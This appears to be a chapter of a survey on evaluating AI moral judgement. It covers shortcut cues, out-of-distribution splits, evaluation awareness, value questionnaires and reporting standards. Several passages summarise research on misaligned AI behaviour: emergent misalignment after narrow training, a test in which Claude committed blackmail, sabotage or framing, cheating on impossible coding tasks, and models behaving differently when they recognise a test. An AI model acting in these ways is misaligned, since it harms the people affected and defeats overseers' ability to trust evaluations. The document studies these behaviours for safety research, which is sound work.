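A breakdown can reveal a shortcut that headline accuracy hides. In the invented test of 400 cases about taking things, model P judges by the owner's consent and model Q by whether the verb is harsh. Both score 80%. Separating the cases by consent leaves both models at 80% in each half, and so does separating them by verb. The difference appears only when the evaluator combines the two:

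| | Cases | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent, harsh verb | 160 | 80% | 100% |
| No consent, mild verb | 40 | 80% | 0% |
| Consent, harsh verb | 40 | 80% | 0% |
| Consent, mild verb | 160 | 80% | 100% |

An evaluator who didn't think to record the verbs would miss this. Burnell and colleagues describe a real system that classified images of ships and horses very well, but researchers later discovered that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the image's source.

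Even Q's striking pattern doesn't prove that the verb determines its verdicts. If all the cases with harsh verbs were also shorter, a model that judged by length would produce the same table. An invariance test on the verb would distinguish between these two explanations.

The gap between honesty and loyalty also has several possible explanations. The model may give loyalty too little weight, or give honesty so much weight that it condemns anyone who lies for a friend. Or the loyalty cases may be harder. This is easier to check when several AI models have been tested, because statistical models like those of Keller and colleagues can estimate each question's difficulty.

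To tell the first two explanations apart, an evaluator could take the loyalty cases that involve a lie and rewrite them so that the friend needs a favour instead. If the model's verdicts then match the labels, its attitude to lying was probably the cause. If the model still excuses people who abandon their friends, it probably gives loyalty too little weight.

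## Does the behaviour carry over to cases unlike the test?

Breaking down a score can reveal weaknesses only on the kinds of case in the test, and users will bring other kinds. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases used to train or test a model and the mix it is given later. Test makers often hold back some cases at random so that nobody can train a model on them. This guards against memorising, but the held-out cases have the same mix as the rest. If the test's writers described most wrong actions with harsh verbs, they did so in the held-out cases too, and a model that learned to rely on the verbs will pass.

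An out-of-distribution split deliberately changes the mix of cases. In the invented test about taking things, the verb matches the label in 80% of cases. Suppose new writers use mild verbs for thefts and harsh verbs for innocent borrowing, so that the verb matches the label in 20% of their 400 cases. Model Q, which classifies by the verb, then scores 20%, while model P, which classifies by consent, still scores 80%.

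Most real models will lie somewhere between the two. If a model judges as P does on a share w of the cases and as Q does on the rest, and the verb matches the label in a share s, then

accuracy = 0.8w + s(1 − w)

On the original test s is 0.8, so the model scores 80% whatever w is. On the new cases it scores 0.2 + 0.6w, so a score of 50% would mean it relies on consent half the time. The new cases reveal this only because they use different verbs. If the new writers had chosen verbs as the original writers did and only moved the stories to an office, Q would have scored 80% again.

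### Models that tie on the main test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Any model that maximises accuracy on such images will use the ink. In an underspecified process, a sound rule and a shortcut fit the data equally well, and arbitrary choices such as the random starting point determine which one the model learns.

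To show this, they took five copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They trained each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on stress tests designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence that shared many words with another usually followed from it, and one stress test removed this pattern. The rank correlation between scores on that test and on the standard one was 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27), so the standard score was almost useless for choosing a robust model.

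The five copies also differed on a test of social stereotypes, with scores spanning 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its design or training method. An ethics report should therefore name the exact version tested, and a company that retrains a model needs to run the split again. These models were small and learned narrow tasks, so current models may vary less.

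### The ETHICS hard test

Hendrycks and colleagues made an early attempt to remove shortcuts from an ethics test by publishing a "Hard Test" alongside the main ETHICS test. They built it by adversarial filtration, which uses models to find and discard easy examples. According to *Ethic-BERT* (2025), two small models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, were trained on the development set and then judged other examples, and those with the largest prediction errors went into the Hard Test. The table gives average scores over the five tasks for models from 2020 and earlier.

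| | Main test | Hard test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0% | 47.9% | 23.1 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0% | 44.1% | 23.9 points |
| BERT-base | 51.6% | 24.0% | 27.6 points |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% | 7.0 points |
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 points |

BERT-base did no better than guessing on the hard test. On the commonsense task alone, its score fell from 86.5% to 48.7%. GPT-3 seems to have held up best, but it started with a smaller lead over guessing. It lost 46% of that lead, close to ALBERT's 49%, while RoBERTa lost 55%.

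BERT and RoBERTa are also the models most closely related to the two filter models, which may explain part of their larger losses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this kind of filtering with 18 models on tasks outside ethics. The filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the filter's base model, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. It also selected cases on which annotators disagreed.

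That last effect can be large. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong, and a filter model is right on 90% of cases, regardless of whether the label is right. Its answers will differ from the labels on 14% of cases, and in about a third of those the label is wrong. A perfect judge would score 68% on a hard set made only of such cases.

The hard test's filter can't ensure that models use deeper moral reasoning instead of statistical shortcuts, although *Ethic-BERT* presents the test as doing so. The filter removes cases that were easy for two small models, whether because of a shortcut or a plain moral fact, and a newer model may rely on shortcuts that those two never learned. Nobody specified how the hard cases differ from the rest, so the drop in performance doesn't show which cues the models had used.

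### Six kinds of split

An evaluator learns more from a drop in performance on new cases by stating in advance how those cases differ from the test. Six differences are especially relevant to ethics. Contamination, where a model's training data includes test cases or close copies of them, can undermine comparisons based on any of the six.

| Split | What it probes | How contamination undermines it |
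|---|---|---|
| New source, such as an advice column instead of crowd workers | Reliance on one group of writers' habits | The new source may also be online |
| Later date, after the model's training data ends | Memorised cases, and changes in language or norms | New cases may retell old ones, and updates may add later data |
| New moral domain, such as confidentiality instead of property | Whether a lesson about one kind of wrong extends to another | The developer may have trained on the new domain too |
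| New format, such as free text instead of fixed options | Reliance on labels, order or layout | The model may remember the verdict from the old format |
| Conversation instead of quiz | Whether the model raises a moral problem while helping a user | Training chats may closely resemble the test |
| Action instead of judgement | Whether the model does what it would approve of | The scenario may be famous, or the developer may have trained on imitations |

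Contamination can also produce a drop in score without any failure to generalise. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of the old cases and gets 60% of all other cases right, old or new. It scores 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% on the old cases and 60% on the new ones. The 20-point gap comes entirely from memorisation, but a reader might attribute it to the new topic.

Evaluators can separate the effect of contamination from the effect of a shift in the cases by using three sets: the old test, a new private set built the same way, and a new private set that differs in a chosen way. Any drop in score from the old test to the first private set suggests contamination, and any further drop on the second is the effect of the shift. Evaluators should change only one thing at a time, because if the source and format both change, they can't tell which caused a gap.

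Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. A confidentiality split may therefore differ from the main test but still resemble the model's training data. Experiments in which researchers control part of the training reduce this uncertainty.

### Narrow training and broad effects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the best-known experiments of this kind, in which Betley and colleagues found that training a model on narrow misconduct, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave in many unrelated situations. They called this emergent misalignment. The paper itself, a follow-up from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on incorrect answers in other fields and from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its responses. The researchers traced much of the effect to patterns of internal activity that they associate with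 "misaligned personas", one of them toxic. Training on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the broad misalignment that follows narrow training varies between evaluation questions. The model's internal activity before that training partly predicted which questions would produce misalignment. A report that tests only one new domain may therefore happen to pick one where the misalignment is mild or one where it is severe.

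Good behaviour trained in one domain can also carry over to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computing. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations about health that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They tested both models on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The health-trained model did better on 17, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 14 improvements and one decline were statistically significant.

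Some of the gains were on tasks very unlike medical advice. When a programming task was impossible to solve honestly, the health-trained model avoided cheating more often, scoring 0.400 compared with 0.136. On a general test of misalignment, the difference was small enough to be noise (0.877 compared with 0.840). When the researchers left health and science out of the special data, they still found gains on health evaluations. A version with data from many domains improved on 44 of 53 evaluations.

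This is strong evidence that the training changed behaviour outside the subject it covered, but weaker evidence about why. A model might have become more honest in general, or it might have learned what graders like. The error bars account for the choice of test samples but not for variation between training runs. Given what D'Amour and colleagues found about random seeds, repeating the training several times would give a more trustworthy estimate of the effect's size.

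Evaluators can also use narrow training to compare moral theories. For *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions, or sets of principles, for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Three reflected consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to defer to humans. Another model rewrote answers to harmful requests according to each constitution, and the researchers trained Mistral on the results. They trained "broad" versions on 500 examples across many kinds of harm, and "narrow" versions on 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. From the narrow sets, they removed any examples that also belonged to a category they planned to test.

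Every narrow version was safer on the untrained categories than the model before safety training. But the constitutions ranked differently in the broad and narrow versions, so the one that did best on familiar cases may not do best on new ones. Del Pinal and colleagues call the ability to extend to new cases projectability and want developers to measure it separately. Their tests cover refusing harmful requests and endorsing statements of principle, but not handling everyday dilemmas.

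### Do reasons carry further than examples?

If moral competence means acting on the morally relevant considerations, a model that learns those considerations should cope better with new cases than one that copies good conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their evaluation put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the model before publishing these scenarios, so their publication could not have contaminated the training data.

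The untreated model misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it on different sets of transcripts:

| Training material | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens (pieces of words) of good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| A similar amount, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens with such reasoning | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas | 1% |

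The result from training on advice is the most striking, because in that training the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, while in the test the model had to act. Training on advice also led to better results on a wider automated assessment. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the wider assessment. An evaluator who had only the original test would have mistaken this narrow fix for a general one.

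Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching principles works better than demonstrating conduct alone, and that doing both works best. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons. To get transcripts with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect human decisions, then deleted those instructions before training. The instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways. When the researchers skipped a final rewrite of the advice, misbehaviour was 19% instead of 1%, which suggests that the quality of the answers matters a great deal. A cleaner experiment would compare training on the same transcripts with and without the reasons.

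Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, are more sceptical. They studied midtraining, an extra stage in which a model reads large numbers of documents before it learns to perform tasks. Their documents described a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. The models later saw correct choices illustrating five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, the 2025 model GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

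Another experiment shows that such learning can be fragile. The researchers gave the model 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. The examples deliberately didn't show which motive to follow, so the earlier documents determined which one the model acted on. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed just 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter, that share fell to 13%.

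Two differences help reconcile the studies. A reason such as "don't coerce people" applies directly to a new case of blackmail, but nobody could work out a sixth arbitrary shipping rule from the other five. Anthropic's transcripts also pointed consistently towards good conduct, while Baines and colleagues deliberately added contradictions. Reasons may help a model extend consistent training to new cases, but may not protect it from training that rewards something else.

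### From quiz to conversation to action

Baines and colleagues found no sign of the contradictory examples when they only talked to the models. One version followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13% of the time, but both described its rules about equally well and endorsed it about equally, so a quiz about principles would have given them similar scores.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* directly compared models' behaviour in quizzes, conversations and actions. The researchers trained one model on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, a second on about as many in which they behave badly, and a third on neither kind. All three were similar in size to the 2025 model o4-mini and received the same reasoning training.

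On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected: the one trained on stories of good behaviour came first and the one trained on stories of bad behaviour came last. In conversation, the two sets of stories had similar effects on most tests, and both sometimes led to better behaviour than no stories. On agentic tasks, where a model could cheat on a programming problem or secretly break rules, average scores did not differ significantly. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the good stories worked. These findings come from one kind of document and one model size, and the training left out the safety stage that companies normally add.

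A model can also describe itself in a way that doesn't match its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained an older open model on six narrow kinds of harm, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. An action split can detect the second kind of model, which questions about its values would miss.

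### When a model recognises the test

Even an action split may not resemble real use if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains that evaluation awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

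A new split doesn't solve the problem if it looks as artificial as the main test. Suppose a model behaves properly in 95% of the cases it recognises as tests and 75% of the rest. If it recognises half the cases in both the main test and the new split, it scores 85% on each, so the gap is zero. In ordinary use, it would score 75% if it mistook no cases for tests.

Researchers have found signs that models often hold information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, which means it had a more than 70% chance of scoring a random test prompt above a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. However, the probes may have picked up differences in style, and a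 model can hold this information without acting on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and another study in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Detecting a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it are separate findings. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

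Developers can check how realistic their tests seem by comparing them with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates are only partly reassuring. OpenAI's comparison of quiz, conversation and action included a more realistic test, in which the model writes the next reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Such cases are harder to recognise as tests, but outsiders usually can't obtain them.

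### Reporting the gap

A reader needs to know what differs between the main test and the split, how large the drop is, and how uncertain it is. If the two sets contain different, independent cases, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, as when comparing two models from their percentages alone. An entry in an ethics report might look like this:

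| | Main test | New-source split |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Crowd workers | Users of an advice service |
| Topics, format and labelling | Borrowing and theft, fixed options, five annotators | The same |
| Written before the model's training data ended? | Yes | No |
| Score | 80% of 400 cases | 70% of 200 cases |
| Average person's match with the majority | 94% | 88% |
| Gap in the model's score | | 10 ± 7.5 points |

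The interval would be wider if a few people each wrote many of the new cases. With 20 writers, ten cases each and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, it grows to ±9.6 points and barely excludes zero. The human figures matter because people also scored 6 points lower on the new cases. Much of the model's drop may therefore come from harder or more divisive cases, and the other 4 points are well within the margin of error. The dates matter because some of the old cases may have been in the model's training data.

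Evaluators should choose the splits before seeing the results and publish all of them. Otherwise, they could report only the split with the smallest gap. They should also state the absolute scores, because a model that gets half the cases right on both sets has no gap but may just be guessing if each case has two options.

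## Which measures say most about reasons and generalisation?

A result is evidence about a model's reasons only if rival explanations predict different results. Four explanations of a good ethics score are worth comparing:

- The model follows the underlying reason, such as whether the owner consented.
- The model follows a shortcut cue, such as a harsh verb.
- The model reproduces majority opinion, giving the verdict that most people would give.
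- The model behaves well because it recognises a test, and may behave differently in ordinary use.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the labels are majority judgements and the cue usually matches them on the main test. "Open" means the explanation makes no definite prediction.

| Measure | Underlying reason | Shortcut cue | Majority opinion | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
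| Accuracy, with its interval | High | High | High | High |
| Flip rate after an irrelevant change | Low | High if the change alters the cue | Low, unless people's verdicts flip too | Low |
| Contrast pairs | Both cases right | One of the two right | Both right if most people see the difference | Both right |
| Match with the human judgement distribution | Open | Open | Close, if the model states percentages | Open |
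| Calibration | Open | Open | Confidence rises with consensus | Open |
| Scores for each combination of fact and cue | Even | Low where cue and label disagree | Even | Even |
| Split that reverses the cue | Little or no drop | Large drop | Little or no drop | Little or no drop |
| Split that doesn't look like a test | Little or no drop | Depends on the cue | Little or no drop | Large drop |

Accuracy can't distinguish any of the four, even with its interval. Contrast pairs and a split that reverses the cue are best at separating an underlying reason from a shortcut. A flip rate or a breakdown can also do this if the evaluator has guessed the cue. Calibration and agreement with human judgements show whether a model registers disagreement, which matters to users but reveals little about why the model reaches a verdict.

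It is hard to tell whether a model follows majority opinion or the underlying reason, because either would lead it to agree with majority labels. To distinguish them, evaluators need cases in which most people overlook something relevant, such as the ETHICS pairs on which two philosophers rejected the workers' label, and someone has to argue that the majority is wrong in those cases. The two explanations also overlap, because to predict what people would say about a new case, a model has to respond to the facts that people respond to.

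Test recognition produces a different result in only one row, so a large set of ordinary tests does nothing to rule it out.

### How strong is the evidence?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(result if explanation 1 is true) / P(result if explanation 2 is true)

A reader's odds for explanation 1 after the test equal their odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

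In the invented 400-case test, model P judges by consent and model Q judges by the verb, but each has an 80% chance of being right on a randomly drawn case. Any given score is therefore equally likely from either model, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 no matter how many cases the evaluator adds.

Now suppose the evaluator draws 50 cases at random from a new set in which the verb matches the label only 20% of the time. P still has an 80% chance of being right on each, but Q's chance is 20%. If the tested model gets 40 right and 10 wrong,

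likelihood ratio = (0.8⁴⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.2⁴⁰ × 0.8¹⁰) = 4³⁰

which is about 10¹⁸. Each right answer multiplies the ratio by 4 and each wrong answer divides it by 4, leaving 30 factors of 4. Fifty well-chosen cases are worth more here than any number of ordinary ones.

Real evidence is far weaker, partly because the calculation treats the cases as independent. If the 50 cases are ten variants of each of five scenarios, and the model gets either all or none of a scenario's variants right, it has in effect got four scenarios right and one wrong, and the ratio is 4³ = 64. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.5 instead, the 50 cases provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the ratio is roughly 2,000.

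The figure of 4³⁰ also applies only to a model that uses the verb every time. Other rivals do much better on the same 50 cases:

| Rival to model P | Chance of being right on each new case | Ratio in favour of P |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the verb every time (model Q) | 20% | about 10¹⁸ |
| Uses the verb half the time and consent otherwise | 50% | about 15,000 |
| Uses the verb one time in ten and consent otherwise | 74% | about 1.6 |
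| Uses another cue that still matches 80% of the labels | 80% | 1 |

The last rival might answer "not wrong" whenever the story contains words of permission, such as "you may". Suppose a reader initially gives Q a probability of 89%, P 10% and this third model 1%. The result practically eliminates Q, but P remains only ten times as probable as the third model, so P's probability can't rise above 91%. To raise it further, the evaluator needs a test on which P and the third model would give different answers, such as a story in which a thief forces the owner to say "you may".

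Evaluators can't calculate an exact ratio for a real model, because nobody knows how often a shortcut would produce the right answer. They can still use the idea when planning a test, by listing the rival explanations and choosing cases where their predictions differ widely.

### Do stated values predict judgements and behaviour?

A measure is also useful if it predicts what a model does outside the test, which psychologists call predictive validity. Most research on this concerns questionnaires and rankings of values, not the six measures discussed here.

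In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two tests that psychologists use with people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about abstract values, for example whether unfairness is relevant to right and wrong. The Moral Foundations Vignettes ask how wrong particular acts are, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. In an earlier study of people, questionnaire answers explained 17% to 38% of the variation in vignette ratings. For the two models, they explained about 10% at most.

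Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of the field, concludes from it that models can't transfer principles between contexts. The study's design doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it treated each run of a model as a separate participant. People differ in their values, but runs of one model may differ only by chance. If a model always valued fairness highly and always condemned cheating, its answers would barely vary between runs, so it too would score near zero. Runs that gave high ratings to one item tended to give high ratings to related items, but this may reflect how a run used the scale more than what it valued.

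Comparing different models avoids this problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the scores with behaviour on related tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on 227 moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people, with a rank correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But they correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour on the tasks. Within model families, larger models tended to appear less racist on the questionnaire but to treat Black users worse when recommending neighbourhoods.

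Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics may trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. Their results make a strong positive relationship between answers to such questions and behaviour on the tasks unlikely, but don't show whether there is a weak one or none. They could compare only 16 models on the tasks, and with so few, unrelated scores often produce correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. The behavioural measures have weaknesses too. The researchers counted "communal" words as a sign of sexism when they appeared more often in women's letters, but the published list of these words includes "her" and "him" and omits "his".

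In 2026, Taubenfeld and colleagues made models' self-reports easier to compare with their advice by turning each questionnaire statement into a set of requests for advice. The self-reports still predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often agreed that people should think before acting but then recommended impulsive actions. The study also measured how closely the same 25 models matched the spread of human choices and how often they followed a human consensus. It is the closest thing to a recent comparison of metrics, but its finding about prediction covers only the self-reports.

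### Do choices predict other choices?

A model's choices may be a better guide to its values than its statements. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* with 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, an AI has to decide whether to report another AI for manipulating results when doing so would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients.

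Each option in a dilemma supports certain values, such as truthfulness or care. When a model picks an option, the values behind it win against the values behind the other. Chiu and colleagues turned these wins into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more, and ranked 16 values for each model. They then compared the ratings of 28 models with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model helps with malicious requests about matters such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with safer behaviour on HarmBench:

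| Value | Rank correlation with safer behaviour |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

This is better evidence of prediction than the questionnaires provide, because none of HarmBench's kinds of misuse appeared in the dilemmas. The evidence is still modest. Individual values account for 16% to 30% of the variation in the models' safety ranks. With 16 values to test, some of the correlations may be false positives, and only the one for sustainability would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and only barely. The models also differ in size and developer, which could affect both their value rankings and their safety.

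Chiu and colleagues also report links between values and risky behaviour within the dilemmas. For instance, an option that supported truthfulness was 78% less likely to involve seeking power. But another language model assigned both the values and the risks to each option, so these links partly reflect how the dilemmas were written.

When asked directly which values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16, but their choices in the dilemmas ranked it first. Across all 16 values, the correlation between stated and chosen priorities was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With so few values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but both are far too low to justify simply asking a model what it values.

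### Rankings that come from averaging

Elo ratings always produce a ranking, even if a model's pairwise choices don't fit one. For example, a model might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Only choices without such cycles, called transitive choices, fit a ranking from most to least wrong.

Averaging can hide cycles. In this invented example, each figure is the probability that a model picks the first violation as the worse of the two:

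| | First set of stories | Second set of stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The majority choices form a cycle in both sets, but the averages give a neat ranking of A, B, C that neither set supports.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this effect in real models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. The researchers used six sets of stories and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

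The majority choices fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of each pair produced a different ranking or different cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. No set had the same ranking as its model's average.

The 36 sets would be hard to produce by chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But if the prompts always list the principles in the same order, a model could also produce a perfect ranking by always picking the first option. Reversing the order within each pair would then reverse the ranking, and in one block Grok's ranking did almost reverse. Wasson and colleagues also inferred the models' preferences from the probabilities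 of the first word, before any reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

These findings are evidence against describing the rating as a stable ranking of values that the model uses to make its choices. The correlations with HarmBench can still hold, because a rating can predict behaviour even when the choices behind it are inconsistent.

### A missing comparison

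A model's actions are harder to predict than its choices in written tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models with good scores on tests of moral judgement can act destructively as agents when they face conflicting goals or social pressure.

No study seems to have compared all six measures as predictors of the same later behaviour. This section therefore ranks them by what the rival explanations predict, and there is little direct evidence of which works best in practice.

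Such a study could calculate the six measures for 30 models from one set of cases, then record how the models behave in realistic tasks that none of the measures used. Accuracy should be the baseline, because a new measure is useful only if it improves on the prediction from accuracy alone. Even 30 models would give imprecise results, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Researchers could get more data by also predicting individual failures, such as whether a model that fails a contrast pair about consent later ignores consent when managing somebody's files.

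### Can behaviour show a model's reasons?

Researchers disagree about how much any set of behavioural tests could establish, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a reason. If a reason is a feature that changes the verdict when it changes, then a claim about a model's reasons is a claim about what the model would do in altered cases, which evaluators can test. A model that relies on a shortcut may pass a few tests, but it will find it harder to keep passing as evaluators change the wording, source, format and relevant facts. If a rule gave the same verdict as judging by consent, for example, in every possible case, it would be hard to call that rule a shortcut.

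Kilov and colleagues make a similar argument for MORPH-1K. They start from earlier evidence that models identify the relevant features of simple cases, and then add distractions. If a model's lists of features stay similar, they count this as evidence that it is responding to moral content, because language model training doesn't guarantee such stability. They limit their conclusion to analysing cases in text, and say that it doesn't extend to moral competence in practice.

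The opposing view is that any finite set of tests leaves several explanations open. Wasson and colleagues note that a process without any moral content could produce perfectly transitive choices. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, warns that results on moral tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model judges by consent when it recognises a test and by something else when it doesn't. More tests of the usual kind can't exclude this, so supporters of this view want evidence from inside the model.

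Nobody can observe a friend's reasons directly, but years of varied behaviour can justify confidence that the friend is honest. Varied behaviour can also be evidence about a language model's reasons. However, good behaviour on a familiar test is weaker evidence about a model than about a friend, because people can assume that a friend's mind works roughly like their own, and because some models have probably been trained on thousands of published honesty tests.

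Internal evidence also needs interpretation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple classifiers could identify moral foundations, such as fairness, from a model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to reach a verdict. The paper also cites evidence that the internal representations can be brittle and biased. Researchers usually call an internal signal "fairness" because it responds to cases about fairness, so they also have to look at behaviour to know what the signal means.

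An intervention would be more convincing. If researchers could suppress the signal for consent without affecting anything else, and the model then stopped distinguishing borrowing from theft, they would have good evidence that its verdicts depended on that signal. This applies the logic of a contrast pair inside the model. Interventions would be especially useful for studying test recognition. If a model behaved worse when its signal for being tested was suppressed, its good behaviour would have depended on recognising the test. For most other rival explanations, a better behavioural test is often available and easier to interpret, so it makes sense to try that first.

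A third view is that a model's reasons don't matter as long as it behaves reliably. People benefit or suffer from what a model does, and most users trust a smoke alarm without asking why it goes off. Chiu and colleagues study choices because a capable model may misrepresent its values when asked, though they don't go as far as this third view. Verdicts can also be useful whatever produces them. MINT Research describes an experiment in which a language model's moral judgements helped to steer a separate AI agent in simulated environments. The agent's immoral behaviour fell by 39%, and it did its tasks just as well.

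Reliability depends on the mix of cases. Somebody who knew only Q's record on the original test would have had no reason to expect it to fail when the verbs changed. Reasons also matter for their own sake in some decisions. A patient who doesn't get a transplant may be entitled to know the actual reason, and an invented justification doesn't provide it, even if the decision was correct.

People who care only about conduct can answer that companies should monitor models in use, which would work well for Q. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, a sample of ten verdicts would contain four or fewer right answers about 97% of the time, compared with less than 1% before the change. But the company has to take the sample soon after the change, and someone has to label the verdicts correctly. Monitoring helps much less with rare errors, or with an agent that can do irreversible harm before anybody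 checks. In those cases, evidence about reasons is valuable even to people who care only about conduct, because it can reveal a likely failure before it happens.

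## What do reporting standards ask for, and are they followed?

The six measures help readers only if evaluators publish them. Several organisations have proposed standards for what an evaluation report should contain. These standards cover language models in general, so they would also apply to ethics evaluations.

### What the main standards require

Two of the proposals have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of the tests a developer has run on a model. The summary lists the languages tested and each test's benchmark, metric, score and prompting method. It has separate sections for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders.

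*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of results from leaderboards, developers and independent evaluators. Its reporting framework draws on 730 recommendations in 52 papers. For each result, the database shows whether a reader has the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different set-ups or organisations agree.

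In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The guide was probably still a draft in July, when *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, linked to the draft version. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and its document adds advice for independent evaluators. Both guides are voluntary.

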